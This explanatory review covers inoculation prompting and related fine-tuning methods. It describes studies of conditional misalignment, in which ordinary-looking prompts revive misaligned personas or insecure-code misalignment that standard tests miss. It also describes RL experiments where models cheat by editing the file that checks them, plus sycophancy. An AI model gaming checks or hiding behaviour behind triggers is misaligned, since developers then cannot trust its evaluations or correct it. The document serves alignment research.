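With no prompt, the whole rise in each logit comes from the biases. When every training example includes an irrelevant sentence, the sentence's weights rise as much as the biases do, so removing the sentence removes half of the rise in each logit. The instruction to speak Spanish already produces 95% Spanish, so the bias for Spanish doesn't move. That instruction is irrelevant to capitals, so removing it removes only half of the rise in the logit for capitals.

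Wichers and colleagues found some support for the intended effect. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training suppressed it better afterward, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a pretrained Qwen model that did not follow instructions. None of the inoculation prompts made it cheat on coding tests before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterward, so something other than a lack of surprise must have contributed.

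### Any fixed prompt can do part of the work

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that conditionalization partly explains the results of inoculation prompting. Training under any fixed prompt can tie everything the model learns to that prompt, including traits the developer wants. Both wanted and unwanted traits then weaken when a tester removes the prompt, so the prompt appears to have selectively blocked the unwanted one.

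A later study repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, some with changes, and added prompts unrelated to the traits. One stated that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, and another told the model that it was a perfume designer in New York. In five of the seven experiments, at least some of these prompts suppressed a trait. The effect was strong when the data taught pairs of styles, such as French and playfulness. It was moderate for bad medical advice, insecure code, cheating on evaluations, and toxic replies to online posts.

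Using different system prompts in training and testing reduced misalignment even when neither prompt mentioned misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt were less misaligned when tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained and tested under that second prompt.

The researchers then replaced the inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which gives traits less of a fixed pattern to depend on. In two pairs of styles, the wanted trait had almost vanished with the fixed prompt, and rewording restored it while keeping the unwanted trait suppressed. In most other experiments, the unwanted trait also came back. Rewording eliminated the reduction in misalignment for insecure code and most of the reduction for cheating on evaluations. These results don't prove that conditionalization caused the whole reduction, because varied wording may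 also interfere with the prompt's intended effect.

The experiment with Spanish and capitals had the opposite result. Training with irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over to chat prompts more strongly than training without them. The irrelevant prompts made no difference on new math questions, because the models already showed both traits almost all the time. Riché and Warncke don't explain this result.

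Their evidence has other weaknesses. Each data point comes from a single training run, the models were weaker than GPT-4.1, and the wanted and unwanted traits were often closely related. Their attempt to repeat the coding experiment was inconclusive. Some inoculation prompts also described everything the data taught, including the wanted trait, which left the model little to learn.

The original papers used unrelated prompts as controls, and these had little effect. Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless string nor a harmless description of a coding assistant prevented misalignment from training on insecure code. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, the data and the sentence used. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting in some cases, but they could not determine how much. They still think inoculation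 prompting mainly suppresses the unwanted trait when it works well.

### A confined behavior can come back

If a behavior depends on a prompt, a similar prompt may bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions about personal matters, with the 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would. Those questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After normal training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had that formatting.

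The researchers trained ten more models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time, and four of those never did. With it, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than in models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some of the models and left it at zero in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the Hitler persona back. A different inoculation prompt confined the persona much better, and it returned only under prompts very close to that one.

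Harmless prompts also brought back misalignment in models inoculated while training on insecure code. One such prompt described the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from what the inoculated models had learned.

Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, and it also occurs without inoculation. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to put its answers in a Python template. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22%. The harmless data that Kaczér and colleagues added to bad medical advice may have hidden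 some misalignment in the same way, since their general questions had no medical content.

Another dataset had poisonous recipes for fish and normal recipes for everything else. A model trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The data separated fish from other food but did not show that the harm should stay within recipes.

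Training GPT-4o on harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, left much less misalignment. After 10,000 such conversations, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

A developer who tests only ordinary prompts would miss most of these failures. Adding the inoculation prompt to the tests isn't enough, because it can be hard to guess which other prompts will bring a behavior back.

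### Showing what to do under other prompts

In ordinary inoculation prompting, every example has the inoculation instruction, so the model is never trained on how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *stratified inoculation prompting*, which needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The clean examples get various other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant facts, requests for the opposite behavior, and explicit orders to reject the inoculation instruction. All the other examples keep the instruction.

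The researchers tested this on six pairs of traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three training runs for each condition. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and stratified training repeated them until they filled 25% of it. These are the results under a standard "helpful assistant" prompt:

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Unwanted: original model | Unwanted: SFT | Unwanted: inoculation | Unwanted: stratified | Wanted: inoculation | Wanted: stratified |
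|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 28 | 69 | 47 | 23 | 94 | 95 |
| French / capitals | 5 | 83 | 12 | 5 | 53 | 71 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 7 | 67 | 16 | 11 | 68 | 81 |
| History / dangerous sports advice | 16 | 82 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 83 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 8 | 90 | 77 | 17 | 88 | 80 |
| If-then guidance / dangerous medical advice | 23 | 95 | 73 | 23 | 83 | 90 |

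*Average trait scores from 0 to 100, from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, rounded.*

Ordinary inoculation worked well for capitals and poetic style but left most of the harmful advice in place. Stratified training brought the unwanted trait close to its original level in most cases and usually kept more of the wanted trait, with technical terms the exception. In the three experiments with harmful advice, stratified training also reduced emergent misalignment, such as from 29% to 13% with financial advice.

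Some of this improvement came from repeating the clean examples, but changing only their prompts also had a large effect on when most of the behaviors appeared. The researchers compared runs without repetition that had the same questions, answers and loss, and differed only in the prompts on the clean 5% of examples. They measured the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that didn't request it. Averaged over the six pairs, the score was 53 when the clean examples had the inoculation prompt, 43 when they all had the "helpful assistant" prompt, and 35 when they had varied prompts. Poetic style was the exception, scoring lowest when the clean examples had the inoculation prompt.

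In the invented example, a clean answer would be in English and in capitals, under some other prompt. Training on enough of these answers would raise the bias for capitals and keep the bias for Spanish low. Together, the clean and mixed examples work like prompt pairs, except that the cue is the developer's instruction instead of something in the user's request.

The clean examples have to be free of the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues included the trait in 5% of them, its average score under prompts that didn't request it rose from 22 to 30. At 50%, the score reached 59. Giving clean answers the inoculation prompt had little effect, so when a developer is unsure whether an example is clean, adding the prompt is the safer choice.

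A developer could instead train on only the clean examples and discard the rest. In a control that repeated the clean 5% for as many steps as the full training, the unwanted traits appeared less often than after stratified training, but the models also learned somewhat less of the wanted traits. The repetition also damaged some models, and in the financial experiment nearly half of the answers were too garbled to score.

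Stratified training does not remove the unwanted behavior. The model trained on French still scored 91 for capitals under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 14 under other requests for capitals. On average, replacing half of the inoculated answers with clean ones roughly halved the unwanted traits under that prompt.

### Taking the cue out of reach

Anyone who uses a model can type an English instruction. Researchers have therefore tried to replace it with something that only the developer controls.

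In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first train the adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, then freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second adapter on the data that mix the two traits. Since the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second one to learn it. They then remove the frozen adapter and keep the second.

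In one experiment, the mixed data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted a model that spoke French without being misaligned. The frozen adapter had learned misalignment from unrelated conversations. The resulting model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt and spoke French about as often. Across nine experiments, the basic method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn how strongly to apply the adapter kept more. The averages are too uncertain to show how large any advantage is.

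The evidence on unexpected triggers is stronger. Three experiments tested system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its key words, or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds brought back unwanted behavior. After the basic adapter method, none raised it above the original model's level. The variants that kept more of the wanted traits had some triggers, but weaker ones. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers for the basic method, though such a search can easily miss one.

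Adapters also work when no instruction can make the model show the unwanted trait, for example because it refuses to produce hate speech or can't yet write in a particular cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases.

Conditionalization may not disappear entirely. When a model was trained with an adapter for an unrelated trait attached, both the wanted and unwanted traits were somewhat weaker after the adapter was removed, as can also happen after training under an irrelevant prompt. An adapter with random weights did not have this effect.

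In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English sentence in the training prompt with a new token that users can't type. They first teach the frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They then fine-tune the model on bad examples that have the token as their system prompt and, as in stratified training, on clean examples. They remove the token before release.

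They compared training with the token to stratified training by typing the English inoculation prompt into the finished models. On the harmful-advice and related tasks where the comparison was informative, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified training and at most 8% after training with the token. In a Qwen model trained on sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The token's meaning mattered. When they skipped the step that teaches this meaning and started the token as a copy of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the behavior back in two of the three models.

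These models also retain the behavior, which returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. They see this as an advantage for abilities that a developer might want to offer only to trusted users, such as knowledge of cyberattacks.

An alternative method called gradient routing sends the updates from bad examples into separate weights, which the developer then deletes. On nearly every task, it left less of the unwanted behavior than training with the token did, but it could also remove behavior the developer wanted to keep. When giving sports advice, a Gemma model included the desired historical background in 13% of its answers after gradient routing, compared with 89% after training with the token.

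Sycophancy was harder to confine. On the greatest-common-divisor problems, a Qwen model confirmed 30% of users' wrong answers after training without inoculation, 18% after stratified training and 27% after training with the token. Users could not type the token, but the model had become more agreeable even when the token was absent, and hiding a trigger does not prevent behavior that occurs without it.

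### Does it work with RL or DPO?

The original papers tested only SFT. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a test with RL, on a task where a model should write an arithmetic expression but can pass by editing the file that checks it. The training prompts included a sentence that pointed to this loophole. Two Qwen models learned to cheat nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the sentence and almost never when it didn't. Conditionalization alone could also produce this difference, so the result doesn't show how the method worked.

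Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on a larger scale. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking in the company's production RL by 75% to 90%, as Dubiński and colleagues describe. The tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the model would behave with it. When the same team added the prompt to finished transcripts and trained on them with SFT, the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, while a separate RL study by Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

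Unlike SFT, RL also carries the risk that an instruction to cheat will lead the model to discover ways of cheating it would not otherwise have tried.

On the other hand, training on the model's own answers may leave weaker triggers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with SFT, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 wrote one set of answers under the inoculation prompt, and a Qwen model wrote another. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt from having any effect. The benefit was also large for a DeepSeek model but did not appear for Qwen.

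Including written reasoning also helped, but most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the answers themselves or the empty reasoning tags. In the DeepSeek model, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning, 6.3% when Qwen reasoned but the researchers deleted the reasoning from the data, and 3.1% when they kept it. The researchers have not tested for such triggers after full RL.

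None of these papers tests inoculation prompting with DPO, but the formulas suggest that it would work less well than with SFT. Under SFT, the push toward a trait in the two-answer illustration is 1 − p, which is close to zero once the instruction has made the trait likely. DPO measures progress from a reference model that sees the same instruction, so if the better answer shows the unwanted trait and the worse one doesn't, the push starts at β/2 however likely the trait already is. Part of the change would still go into the weight on the prompt, as it does with an irrelevant sentence, but that would confine the wanted traits just as much.
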